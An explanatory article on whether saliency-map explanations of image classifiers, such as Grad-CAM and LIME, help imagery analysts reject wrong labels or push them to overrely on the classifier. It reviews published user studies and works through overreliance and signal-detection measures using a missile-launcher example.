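# Saliency maps and other image-classifier explanations: do they help imagery analysts catch wrong outputs, or accept them?

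## What a saliency map shows and what it is supposed to do

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to an image, or to part of one, usually with a confidence score. A saliency map, or heatmap, is an overlay on the image that marks the areas that most influenced the label. Most classifiers today are neural networks with millions of internal numbers, and nobody can tell directly from those numbers why a network produced a label. Researchers developed heatmaps to give people something they can look at and judge. In an intelligence tool, the user is an imagery analyst, who has to identify what is on the ground and allow for an opponent who wants her to get it wrong.

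Suppose an analyst opens a satellite image of a clearing beside a forest road. The classifier has drawn a box around a vehicle at the edge of the trees and labeled it "missile launcher, 93%". The saliency map covers the vehicle in red, which fades through yellow into the grass. The vehicle is a smudge about forty pixels long. The analyst can report a launcher or overrule the classifier.

To produce the 93%, the network computes a raw score for every label on a fixed list (launcher, lorry, crane, bus) and converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. The figure therefore only compares "launcher" with the other labels on the list. If "inflatable copy of a launcher" is not on the list, it gets no share. The analyst also can't assume that 93 out of 100 labels with this score are right unless somebody has checked the scores against images whose contents are known.

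### How Grad-CAM computes the red patch

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced gradient-weighted class activation mapping, which has become the most used saliency-map method. Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, and 57.4% of them used this method.

Grad-CAM applies to networks that pass an image through a stack of convolutional layers. Each layer produces a set of feature maps, which are small grids with high values wherever some learned pattern occurs in the image. Early layers respond to patterns such as edges, and late layers to larger ones such as object parts. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, because its feature maps still show where each pattern occurred and the layers after it lose that information.

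Call the raw score for "launcher" $y^c$, and call the value of feature map number $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$ $A_{ij}^k$. For every cell, the software computes how much the launcher score would change if the value in that cell rose slightly. This quantity is the gradient. Averaging the gradients over all $Z$ cells of one feature map gives a single weight for that map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

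The software then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the weighted maps together cell by cell, and sets every negative total to zero (an operation called ReLU):

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Finally it enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the image and colours it in.

In a toy example with two feature maps, each a two-by-two grid, the first map holds 0, 4, 0, 1 (left to right, top to bottom) and has a weight of 0.5. The second holds 3, 0, 3, 1 and has a weight of −0.2, so its pattern counts against "launcher". The weighted sum is −0.6, 2.0, −0.6, 0.3. Setting the negative values to zero gives a heatmap of 0, 2.0, 0, 0.3, which highlights the top-right cell strongly and the cell below it faintly. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because those cells probably belong to other categories, and they report that without this step the maps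 sometimes spread beyond the object.

In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the grid is only 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a block 16 pixels wide in a 224-pixel-wide image. If a pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, that block is nearly five metres across. A launcher twelve metres long and three wide fills two and a half cells in one direction and less than one in the other. The smooth red patch on the analyst's screen is an enlargement of those few cells, and it cannot separate the launch tube from the cab. Display software also commonly stretches the colours so that the highest value is always red, so labels scored at 40% and 93% can have equally vivid maps.

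Other methods leave the inside of the network alone and hide parts of the image to see what happens to the label. The best known is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME cuts the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, makes many copies in which a random selection of patches is greyed out, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model $g$, with one weight per patch, to the classifier's outputs $f$ by minimising

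$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

where $z$ is a copy, $z'$ is the list of patches left visible in it, and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The patches with the largest positive weights are the explanation. *RISE*, a later method, also feeds the classifier randomly masked images, and the 2018 paper of that name stresses that it needs no access to the network's parameters or gradients. That could matter to an agency that has bought a closed product, since Grad-CAM needs such access. Hiding things is slow, though: Ribeiro and colleagues needed around ten minutes per image for a large network on the hardware of the time, while Grad-CAM needs one pass forward through the network and part of a pass back. It also has a blind spot, which Ribeiro and colleagues point out themselves. If a classifier calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro", greying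 out patches will never reveal it, because the cue is everywhere at once. A tint or haze peculiar to one satellite would escape in the same way.

### Where, but not what

A heatmap doesn't show which pattern the network responded to. In the toy example, the hot corner got its 2.0 from the first feature map, but the sum over $k$ keeps only the total. An analyst who sees a vehicle highlighted in red can't tell whether the network responded to a launch tube, the length of the chassis, the vehicle's shadow or a paint scheme common in the training images, because the patch would look much the same in each case.

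*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that knowing which part of an image a network relies on does not tell the user what the network does with that part. It shows two saliency maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Anyone who saw only the husky map would think it gave a sensible reason for the label.

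Grad-CAM partly solves this problem because it can compute a map for any label on the list. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues get a map over the cat for "tiger cat" and one over the dog for "boxer". The older pixel-level methods they compare it with give nearly identical maps for both labels. But the animals in their example are in different places. The clearing contains only one vehicle, so the maps for "launcher", "crane" and "lorry" would presumably all highlight it.

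### The promise, and the experiment behind it

The argument for showing heatmaps anyway is that people have knowledge the classifier lacks. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a doctor who receives the prediction "flu" along with the symptoms that counted for and against it, and can then judge whether the reasoning is sound. They name medical diagnosis and terrorism detection as fields where nobody should act on a prediction on blind faith. In the clearing example, an analyst who saw the red patch on the road junction and not on the vehicle is supposed to notice the bad reason and reject the label.

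Their best-known evidence is a small study with pictures of wolves and huskies. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but a husky in snow was labelled a wolf and a wolf without snow was labelled a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same images with LIME explanations, which highlighted the snow, and answered the questions again.

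Of the 27 participants, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing the explanations and 3 did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow or background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

The shift is large, but the explanations may not be its only cause. The same people answered twice, and no separate group took a second look without explanations, so some of the change may come from being asked again. The students had learned about spurious cues in their coursework, and the cue was a whole snowfield that anyone can name. The study also did not include a sound classifier, so it cannot show whether the explanations would have reduced users' trust in a good one.

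The students correctly learned that the classifier had a bad reason for its labels, yet eight of its ten labels were correct. The analyst needs to know whether a particular label is correct. A red patch on the road junction does not mean the label "launcher" is wrong, because launchers do park near roads, and a red patch on the vehicle does not mean the label is right, because the vehicle may be a crane.

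*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) repeated the wolf-and-husky test with better controls and 242 people recruited online. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps. Those who had studied with Grad-CAM maps predicted 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the answers correctly in the three rounds, compared with 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% for those who had studied without maps. A third group studied with maps computed from the image alone, not from the classifier, and did slightly worse than the group without maps, so the gain did not come merely from having an overlay.

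So the original finding holds up, at least for a cue like snow. The same researchers then tried a classifier that often confuses kit foxes with red foxes, and in a test with 241 people, none of the six heatmap methods helped. Their explanation is that a heatmap doesn't show what the network responds to in the highlighted region. It can show that the ears matter, but not whether the network responds to a pointed ear or a broad one. Across their data sets, heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. That correlation covers only three sets of images, but the explanation is plausible. It is discouraging for the clearing, because telling a launcher from a heavy crane, or from a good copy of a launcher, looks much more like the fox problem than the snow problem.

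The papers that introduced LIME and Grad-CAM also contain early hints that explanations can make people more willing to accept wrong outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues show a picture of an acoustic guitar that a Google classifier labels "electric guitar", and LIME highlights the fretboard. They write that this "enhances trust in the classifier (even if the top predicted class is wrong)", since the mistake is a reasonable one. Selvaraju and colleagues say that with Grad-CAM the mistakes in several misclassified images "seem justifiable". That may be the right lesson for an engineer judging whether a network is broadly sound, but a wrong label that looks justifiable can mislead an analyst deciding about one vehicle. Selvaraju and colleagues also tested trust by asking 54 online workers which of two networks seemed more reliable from their heatmaps, and the workers leaned towards the better network.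 But the test used only images that both networks had labelled correctly, so it could not show how a heatmap affects a person facing a wrong label.

### Ways for the analyst to go wrong

Overreliance means accepting the machine's output when it is wrong, measured as the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts. Underreliance means rejecting the output when it is right. If an analyst reviews 200 labels, 40 of them wrong, and accepts 10 of the wrong ones, her overreliance is 25%. If she also rejects 16 of the 160 correct labels, her underreliance is 10%. A heatmap that made her suspicious of everything would lower the first rate and raise the second, so neither rate is very informative alone. To isolate the heatmap's effect, an experimenter needs a prediction-only condition, a comparison group that sees the label, with or without the confidence score, but no explanation.

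Müller sorts the experiments by the task people were given. In an AI-focused task, a person judges or predicts what the classifier is doing, such as whether it depends on snow, which is how she classifies the wolf-and-husky study. In an image-focused task, the person decides what the image shows. Judging whether the classifier's label is right is image-focused, since the answer depends on what is in the picture, although Müller classes some experiments of this sort as AI-focused and admits that the distinction is not sharp. Of her 68 studies, 54.4% were AI-focused, 39.7% were image-focused and the rest were both. The analyst at the clearing has an image-focused task. Much of the enthusiasm for heatmaps is based on AI-focused tasks, but Müller found mixed results across the studies, with benefits rarer in image-focused tasks.

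### Inputs made to deceive

An imagery analyst expects opponents to have staged some of what she sees to mislead her. A deceptive input is an image, or a scene in it, that an opponent has arranged or altered to cause a false reading. Different kinds of deceptive input differ in whom they fool.

A decoy is a stand-in, such as an inflatable or plywood launcher parked where a real one might park. The image accurately records a scene arranged to deceive. A classifier that labels a good decoy "missile launcher" is responding to the features it learned, so a faithful heatmap, one that reflects what drove the label, should show a red patch on the tube and chassis. Camouflage, such as nets, paint or a false lorry body, instead leads the classifier to give a harmless label or none. Without a label, the analyst may get no heatmap to inspect.

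An opponent can alter or generate an image without changing anything on the ground, for example by pasting a launcher into a real scene, erasing one, or using a generative program to produce the whole image.

*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (Stock and Cisse, 2017) defines an adversarial image as a copy of an image, changed so little that a person cannot tell the two apart, that causes the network to give a wrong label. To make one, an attacker searches the images within a small distance of the original for the one on which the network errs most. In one of the paper's examples, a jeep is labelled "ambulance". Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog until their network labelled it "airliner" with more than 99.99% confidence. An opponent who cannot access the image file might try something similar on the ground, with a pattern painted on a roof or printed on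 a tarpaulin. An analyst would see odd markings, but a classifier might label them as something else.

An analyst who looks at the altered jeep still sees a jeep, so she can check the label by eye. A good decoy is built to fool people, so to catch it she needs evidence beyond the picture, such as tyre tracks, a heat reading or last week's image of the same clearing.

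## How to measure whether explanations make people accept wrong outputs

To find out whether heatmaps mislead its analysts, an agency needs to measure how often each test group accepts wrong labels (overreliance) and how often it accepts right ones (100% minus underreliance). *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), which deals with language models, notes that researchers have often measured overreliance and underreliance separately.

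Total accuracy, the share of all decisions that come out right, is still the more common figure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tested whether people rely on a machine's advice when it is right and not when it is wrong. Sixteen of them reported accuracy, 13 a measure of overreliance and 8 a measure of underreliance. Accuracy mixes the two rates. If $w$ is the share of labels that are wrong, $H$ the share of right labels accepted and $F$ the share of wrong labels accepted, then

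$$\text{accuracy} = (1-w)\,H + w\,(1-F)$$

Any classifier worth buying has a small $w$, at least on the images its makers tested, so $F$ has little effect on the total, even though $F$ is the rate a heatmap is meant to reduce.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two equally skilled groups of analysts each judge the same 200 labels, of which 20 are wrong. One group sees the label and the confidence score, and the other also sees a heatmap.

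| | Label only | Label and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 162 of 180 (90%) | 171 of 180 (95%) |
| Wrong labels accepted | 6 of 20 (30%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Accuracy | 88% | 91% |

With the heatmap, analysts accept nine right labels they would otherwise have rejected, but they also accept three more wrong ones. Accuracy still goes up because there are so many more right labels than wrong ones, so anyone who looked only at the bottom row would choose the heatmap.

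Now suppose an opponent uses decoys and altered images to make 80 of the 200 labels wrong, and the analysts accept right and wrong labels at the same rates as before. The label-only group accepts 24 wrong labels and the heatmap group accepts 36. Accuracy is 82% without the heatmap and 79% with it, so the heatmap now lowers accuracy instead of raising it.

The point where it changes over is easy to work out. The heatmap gains 5 points on right labels and loses 15 on wrong ones, so the two effects cancel when $0.05(1-w) = 0.15w$, which gives $w = 0.25$. More generally, if accepting a wrong label costs $k$ times as much as rejecting a right one, the break-even share of wrong labels is

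$$w^* = \frac{\Delta H}{\Delta H + k\,\Delta F}$$

where $\Delta H$ and $\Delta F$ are the rises in the two acceptance rates. With $k = 3$ the break-even share falls to 10%, which is the share of wrong labels the example started with. So on those first 200 images, where accuracy rose by three points, the heatmap would be worth nothing at all.

The agency has to choose $k$ itself, and the right value depends on the label. If rejecting a correct "missile launcher" is three times as bad as reporting a launcher that isn't there, $k$ is one third and the heatmap is worth using until half the labels are wrong. But if the classifier has called a camouflaged launcher "lorry", accepting the wrong label means missing the launcher, so $k$ should be higher. An opponent can also raise $w$ on the day it matters most. Assuming that the two rates stay constant is optimistic too, because a good decoy is harder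 to reject than an ordinary classifier mistake.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of this trade-off. It compared two ways of using a machine's judgement across ten data sets, including skin cancer images, deepfake videos and hotel reviews. In the first, people saw the machine's advice and then decided. In the second, a person and the machine judged each case separately, and another person settled disagreements. The second method was 10.4 percentage points more accurate when the machine was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the machine was right 77% of the time. By the formula above, the two methods would be equally accurate if the machine were wrong about 47% of the time.

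### Readier to agree, or better at judging?

A rise in both acceptance rates could mean that the analysts have only become less strict. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signal from noise, measures strictness separately from skill. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who check AI outputs, and Berger and colleagues take the same approach.

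Suppose that every label gives the analyst some sense of how well it fits the picture. Right labels fit better on average, but there is overlap, and she accepts any label whose fit is above some threshold. Her skill is the distance between the average right label and the average wrong one, written $d'$. Her strictness is the position of the threshold, called the criterion and written $c$:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

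The function $z$ converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.9)$ is 1.282 and $z(0.3)$ is −0.524. The formulas assume that fit follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong labels. A criterion of zero means the analyst leans towards neither accepting nor rejecting labels, and a negative criterion means she leans towards accepting them.

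In the invented example, the label-only group has a $d'$ of 1.81 and a criterion of −0.38, while the heatmap group has a $d'$ of 1.77 and a criterion of −0.76. The heatmap made the analysts much more willing to accept labels but no better at telling right labels from wrong ones. If the label-only group lowered its criterion to −0.76, it would accept 95% of right labels and 44% of wrong ones, almost the same rates as the heatmap group.

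With another invented heatmap, analysts accept 92% of right labels and only 20% of wrong ones. Their $d'$ is 2.25, a real improvement in telling right labels from wrong ones. Yet when 20 of 200 labels are wrong, their accuracy is 90.8%, slightly below the 91% for the heatmap that only made people agree more. When 80 are wrong, their accuracy is 87%, against 79% for that heatmap.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found something like the first pattern in an experiment with 290 people. Participants saw 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present among them. Some had no help, some got a recommendation that was right 70% of the time, and some got the recommendation with an explanation and signs of how uncertain it was. Neither accuracy nor $d'$ differed significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. Compared with the no-help group, it was 0.19 lower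 for people who got only the recommendation and 0.34 lower for those who also got the explanation and signs of uncertainty. Knowing more about the task was associated with a higher $d'$ but not with a different criterion.

This is evidence that help can change how strict people are without changing their accuracy, but the study differs from the clearing task. Its participants were lay people doing word puzzles. The "signal" in the analysis was the presence of the theme, so the lower criterion means that people were more willing to say the theme was there, which is not quite the same as being more willing to agree with the machine.

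Berger and colleagues measured agreement with the machine directly. Four of their data sets included explanations, 16 versions in all. They found no clear pattern in how explanations affected $d'$ or the criterion, though one might expect explanations to raise the first and lower the second. However, three of the four sets consist of written reviews, and only the skin cancer set involved heatmaps on images.

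### What the comparison group should see

Benk and Miller's figures also show why the comparison group must see the label. If they had tested only the no-help group and the group with explanations, they would have found a shift of 0.34 and might have attributed all of it to the explanation. But the recommendation alone accounts for 0.19. The other 0.15 comes from everything added to it, which includes the signs of uncertainty as well as the explanation.

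The same thing can happen with an imagery tool. People tend to shift their answers towards a label they see, with or without a heatmap. If the agency compares analysts who have the classifier and its heatmap with analysts who have neither, it measures the combined effect of both, and the benefit of a useful classifier can hide the harm done by the heatmap. The agency is choosing between the tool with the heatmap and the same tool without it, so analysts in the prediction-only condition should see the same images, labels and confidence scores as the heatmap group, for the same length of time. A third group with no classifier is worth including to test whether the labels help at all, but it can't isolate the heatmap's effect.

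### Trust ratings and automatic scores

Asking analysts how far they trust a tool takes less work than checking their decisions one by one, and having software grade the heatmaps takes even less. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) used both methods alongside a test of what people could actually do. The main analysis included 166 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology. Each worked with one kind of heatmap, made with Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation passes only positive gradients back through the network and produces something like a line drawing of an object's edges.

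In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three images from one category with their heatmaps. They estimated what share of that category the classifier labels correctly, then predicted whether it would label each of six more images correctly. Afterwards they rated their trust in the heatmaps and in the classifier, and their satisfaction with the explanations. Kares and colleagues also computed seven standard automatic scores for the heatmaps.

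| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the heatmaps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Average error in estimating the classifier's accuracy (points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Automatic scores on which it did best (of 7) | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The result depends on the measure. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, so a questionnaire alone would not have distinguished the explanations. Guided Backpropagation did best on the automatic scores, but people estimated the classifier's accuracy best with Grad-CAM. Even with Grad-CAM, they got 37% of their individual predictions wrong, compared with 50% for random guessing. Part of Grad-CAM's small lead may come from the layout, since its colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, while the LIME photographs were faint and the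 Guided Backpropagation maps had no photograph behind them.

Kares and colleagues then checked whether people also judged better the categories whose heatmaps scored better. For two of the scores, this was true in two of the three groups, and better scores were never significantly linked to worse human judgements. One was deletion, which blacks out the highlighted pixels first and records how fast the classifier's confidence drops. The other was localisation, the share of the heatmap that falls inside a box drawn round the object. However, they cite two earlier studies in which localisation did not predict how well people judged whether a label was right. For each of the other five scores, better scores were significantly linked to worse human estimates in at least one group.

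The study doesn't directly measure whether explanations make people accept wrong outputs, because participants judged the classifier rather than deciding whether to accept its labels. Everyone saw heatmaps, so it also can't show whether any of the three works better than a bare label. It does show that neither a questionnaire nor a score reliably identifies the heatmap that people use best.

This is to be expected, because an automatic score describes only how a heatmap relates to a network, and a trust rating, though it comes from the analyst, doesn't show which labels were wrong. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may report high trust in a system because it agrees with them, and may rely on a system they distrust because they have to. In the invented example, the heatmap group could honestly report more trust than the other group, and its 91% accuracy would seem to justify that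 trust, even though it accepted 50% more errors.

### What published overreliance figures count

In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people first gave their own answer, then saw the machine's advice, then could change their minds. Researchers can then see who moved, and many report two measures built on those movements. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, give the formulas for both, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

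$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switched to right advice}}{\text{switched to right advice} + \text{kept own wrong answer}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{kept own right answer}}{\text{kept own right answer} + \text{switched to wrong advice}}$$

Both count only cases in which the person and the machine disagreed at first, which has a large effect on the numbers. Suppose the analysts in the heatmap group only have to decide "launcher or not", and they answer before they see the label. Of the 20 wrong labels, say they made the same mistake themselves on 5 and had the right answer on 15, then switched to the wrong label on 4 of those 15. They accepted 9 of the 20 wrong labels, so overreliance is 45%. RSR is 11 out of 15, or 73%, which means they gave way to the wrong label in 27% of the cases where they were right at first.

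Raees and Papangelis list a third version, which divides the number of right answers changed to wrong ones by the number of all initial disagreements. If the analysts also disagreed at first with 30 of the right labels, this comes to 4 out of 45, or 9%. The same 200 decisions therefore yield an overreliance of 45%, 27% or 9%, so anyone comparing two papers has to check which formula each one used.

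Whether a study counts all decisions or only disagreements can reverse whether people seem too trusting. Berger and colleagues also count only disagreements. Their participants followed correct advice that contradicted them 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time. By the formula for $c$, this gives a criterion of about +0.6, a strong lean towards rejecting. The invented analysts, with all their decisions counted, lean towards accepting. These results are compatible because people readily accept a label that matches what they already think but are slow to accept one that doesn't.

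For a tool that will face decoys, the agency should count every wrong label an analyst accepts, including labels that match her own first judgement. RAIR and RSR leave out those matches for a good reason, since an analyst who thought the vehicle was a launcher before she saw the label was not misled by the label. But a well-made decoy is built to make the analyst see a launcher and the classifier label it one, and the heatmap may still do harm by settling a doubt that would have sent her to look for tyre tracks. The agency can use the prediction-only group to estimate how many of the wrong labels analysts would have accepted without the heatmap.

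## What experiments with ordinary users found when the classifier was wrong

Most researchers who test heatmaps recruit laypeople, usually through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of the 68 studies that Müller reviewed, at least 61.8% used laypeople and 69.1% used images that laypeople can easily classify. Imagery analysts have more training and look at harder images. But there are many of these experiments, and some report separately what people did with right and wrong labels.

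### Adding up the studies

Of Müller's 68 studies, which come from 52 publications, 47 compared heatmaps with no heatmaps. She found some benefit in 55.3% of the 47, some drawback in 29.8% and some null effect in 70.2%. The percentages overlap because one study can count in all three groups. Folke and colleagues (2021), for instance, found that heatmaps helped people notice a classifier's errors but made them worse at predicting its answers for ordinary pictures that it had labelled correctly. In her table, Müller counts that study once as a benefit and once as a drawback.

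The figures also aren't a tally of evidence for and against heatmaps, because a study counts as a benefit if it reports one for any group of images or any measure, however small the effect. The study of 27 students who looked at wolves and huskies counts as much as a trial with more than 1,000 people. Müller set no minimum standard of quality, and only 52.9% of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance. She searched the literature in February 2024, so newer work is missing.

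Müller found that in AI-focused tasks, heatmaps mostly helped when the classifier was wrong, and did nothing or did harm when it was right. In image-focused tasks, they helped only when the classifier was right. She finds this plausible because people use the heatmap differently in each kind of task. To judge the classifier, they have to notice that it is doing something odd, which an odd heatmap can show. To judge the picture, they have to find the right information in it, and a classifier with the wrong label is a poor guide to that.

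If the pattern holds for the analyst, whose task is image-focused, a heatmap will help her accept more correct labels but won't help her reject wrong ones. The evidence for image-focused tasks is thin. Müller cites one medical study and four studies in which people learned to tell similar categories apart, but her table lists two of those four as AI-focused. Older research on software that marks possible targets in an image points the same way. People do better when the marks are right, but when the marks are wrong they miss real targets and report ones that aren't there. Müller notes that heatmap studies have rarely separated the machine's misses from its false alarms. An agency worried about both camouflage and decoys would want to know the effect of each.

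In the learning studies, novices who saw heatmaps as feedback while practising on similar species of butterfly or bird classified more accurately in a later test. Heatmaps on correctly labelled images might help train new analysts, regardless of their effect on experienced ones.

### Guessing the classifier's mistake

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, tested whether heatmaps explain a classifier's errors well enough to help people guess its wrong answers. Each of 150 online workers saw a photograph and its correct label, learned that the classifier had misidentified it, and tried to pick the classifier's wrong label from five options. The other four options were drawn at random from the classifier's 1,000 labels. Some workers also saw five heatmaps of the photograph, one of them made with Grad-CAM.

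In the first experiment, workers without heatmaps found the wrong label 81% of the time and workers with heatmaps 73% of the time. But the two groups saw different photographs, and most workers took part in both. In the second experiment, five workers with heatmaps and five without judged each of 200 new photographs, and nobody could be in both groups. Workers with heatmaps scored 63%, against 73% for workers without.

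The effect of heatmaps depended on the kind of mistake. In 112 of the 200 photographs, the classifier had confused two similar-looking things, and workers scored 66% with heatmaps and 84% without. In 18 photographs, it seemed to have relied on the surroundings, for example by labeling a bathroom with no curtain "shower curtain", and workers scored 41% with heatmaps and 59% without. When the classifier had used only part of an object, or had named a different object in the same photograph, workers did slightly better with heatmaps, but the differences were not statistically significant.

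The result for look-alikes agrees with the fox test by Colin and colleagues. The bathroom result is more surprising, since heatmaps are supposed to expose that kind of mistake, though it comes from only 18 photographs. Shen and Huang suggest that the heatmaps may be too crude, or may work badly on images the classifier gets wrong. They also acknowledge that showing five at once may have caused interference. Another possibility is that workers without heatmaps picked the option that looked most like the photograph. That works well when the other four options are random, and the heatmaps may have distracted people from doing it.

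Every worker knew that the label was wrong, so this experiment can't measure overreliance. But it suggests that a heatmap won't necessarily help an analyst better understand an error she already suspects.

### Believing wrong predictions

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) put people in a position closer to the analyst's. They ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each. In some, participants saw a photograph with an explanation of the classifier's prediction and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. Kim and colleagues hid the predicted label so that people would judge from the explanation and not from what they already knew about birds or household objects.

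The researchers tested four kinds of explanation: Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small patches of the image and can display that evidence directly as a heatmap. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with prototypes, which are patches of training images that the network treats as typical.

| Explanation | Images | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
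|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| Grad-CAM | General photographs | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet | Birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| BagNet | General photographs | 66.0% | 64.4% |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |

In every row, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. The formulas for skill and strictness give a $d'$ of about 0.15 and a criterion of about −0.52 for the Grad-CAM result for birds. These values are rough because they come from group averages, but they mean people could barely tell right predictions from wrong ones and leaned towards believing both.

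The experiment had no condition in which people saw only the prediction because, as Kim and colleagues explain, people who saw neither the label's name nor an explanation would have had nothing to go on. So the results show how often people believe a wrong prediction that comes with a heatmap, but not whether the heatmap makes them believe it more often. Hiding the name also kept people from doing what an analyst would do first, which is to compare the word "launcher" with the vehicle in the picture. Müller's table nevertheless lists a benefit and no harm for this experiment, apparently because people did better than random guessing when the prediction was right.

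In a second kind of test, participants saw four possible predictions for one photograph, each with its own explanation, and chose the one they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM and birds, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier's first choice was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. Random guessing would have given 25%. Kim and colleagues also asked which prediction the classifier had preferred. Even when the classifier was wrong, participants identified its choice 53.6% of the time. Participants evidently learned something from the heatmaps about what the classifier preferred, but this didn't help them find the right bird when the classifier was wrong.

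*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, because people differ widely in how they score them. The criticism concerns the tests of prototype methods and doesn't apply to the task of choosing between four predictions, which doesn't depend on a rating.

Participants still liked having explanations. Kim and colleagues asked how accurate a classifier without explanations would have to be before people preferred it to the one with explanations they had just used. On average they wanted 6.2% higher accuracy for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9% higher for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. If analysts feel the same way, they would say in a survey that they prefer having the heatmap even if it did nothing to help them catch errors, and their preference would be strongest where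 errors do the most harm.

### Heatmaps that made no difference

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, ran a randomised trial that included a prediction-only condition. Their 1,058 online participants guessed people's ages from photographs of faces, with or without an estimate from a neural network trained for the task. The network gives a number, not a label, so participants did not accept or reject its output. Chu and colleagues measured how far each guess was from the true age and from the network's estimate.

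Chu and colleagues made the heatmaps with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradients for each pixel as the image changes step by step from a neutral starting image into the real one. They varied the heatmap but not the estimate. One group saw genuine heatmaps, which mostly marked the area around the eyes and the lines of the face. Another group saw heatmaps from a second network, trained on photographs whose backgrounds got brighter or darker with the person's age. These heatmaps often marked the background as well as the face. A third group saw random blotches near the edge of the photograph.

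| What participants saw | Average error (years) |
|---|---|
| Face only | 10.0 |
| Face and estimate | 8.4 |
| Face, estimate and genuine heatmap | 8.0 |
| Face, estimate and heatmap from the second network | 8.5 |
| Face, estimate and random heatmap | 8.7 |

The estimate helped, but none of the heatmaps changed the result significantly. The trial had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year, so a smaller benefit from the genuine heatmaps is possible.

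The random blotches are the closest equivalent in these experiments to the red patch on the road junction, which is supposed to make an analyst distrust the label. People who saw them did not move significantly further from the network's estimate than people who saw no heatmap, even for faces on which the estimate was inaccurate. Participants rated the random explanations only a little lower than the genuine ones for being clear and reasonable (4.71 versus 5.37 out of 7). One person noticed that the network had done badly at finding the face, but wrote that the ages "sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

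That person's reasoning was sensible, because the estimates came from a good network. It would be less sensible for an analyst facing an opponent who had worked out when the network fails. Chu and colleagues also looked at cases in which people guess well and the network does badly. In those cases, people who saw the estimate with the genuine heatmap did significantly worse than people who saw only the face, so the heatmap did not keep bad estimates from misleading them.

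The participants had only a short guide to reading heatmaps and spent five or six seconds on each face. An analyst would have more training and time. Chu and colleagues mention earlier work on a different task in which such training did not improve people's performance when they also saw the machine's prediction.

### Why a heatmap can persuade

Ray and colleagues (2021), cited in Müller's review, found that people tend to infer that a classifier is correct when its heatmap marks the informative part of the image. Maehigashi and colleagues (2023) found that well-placed, easily understood heatmaps made people agree more with the classifier's predictions, whether right or wrong. Nguyen and colleagues (2021), whom Müller also cites, also found that people agreed more with wrong predictions.

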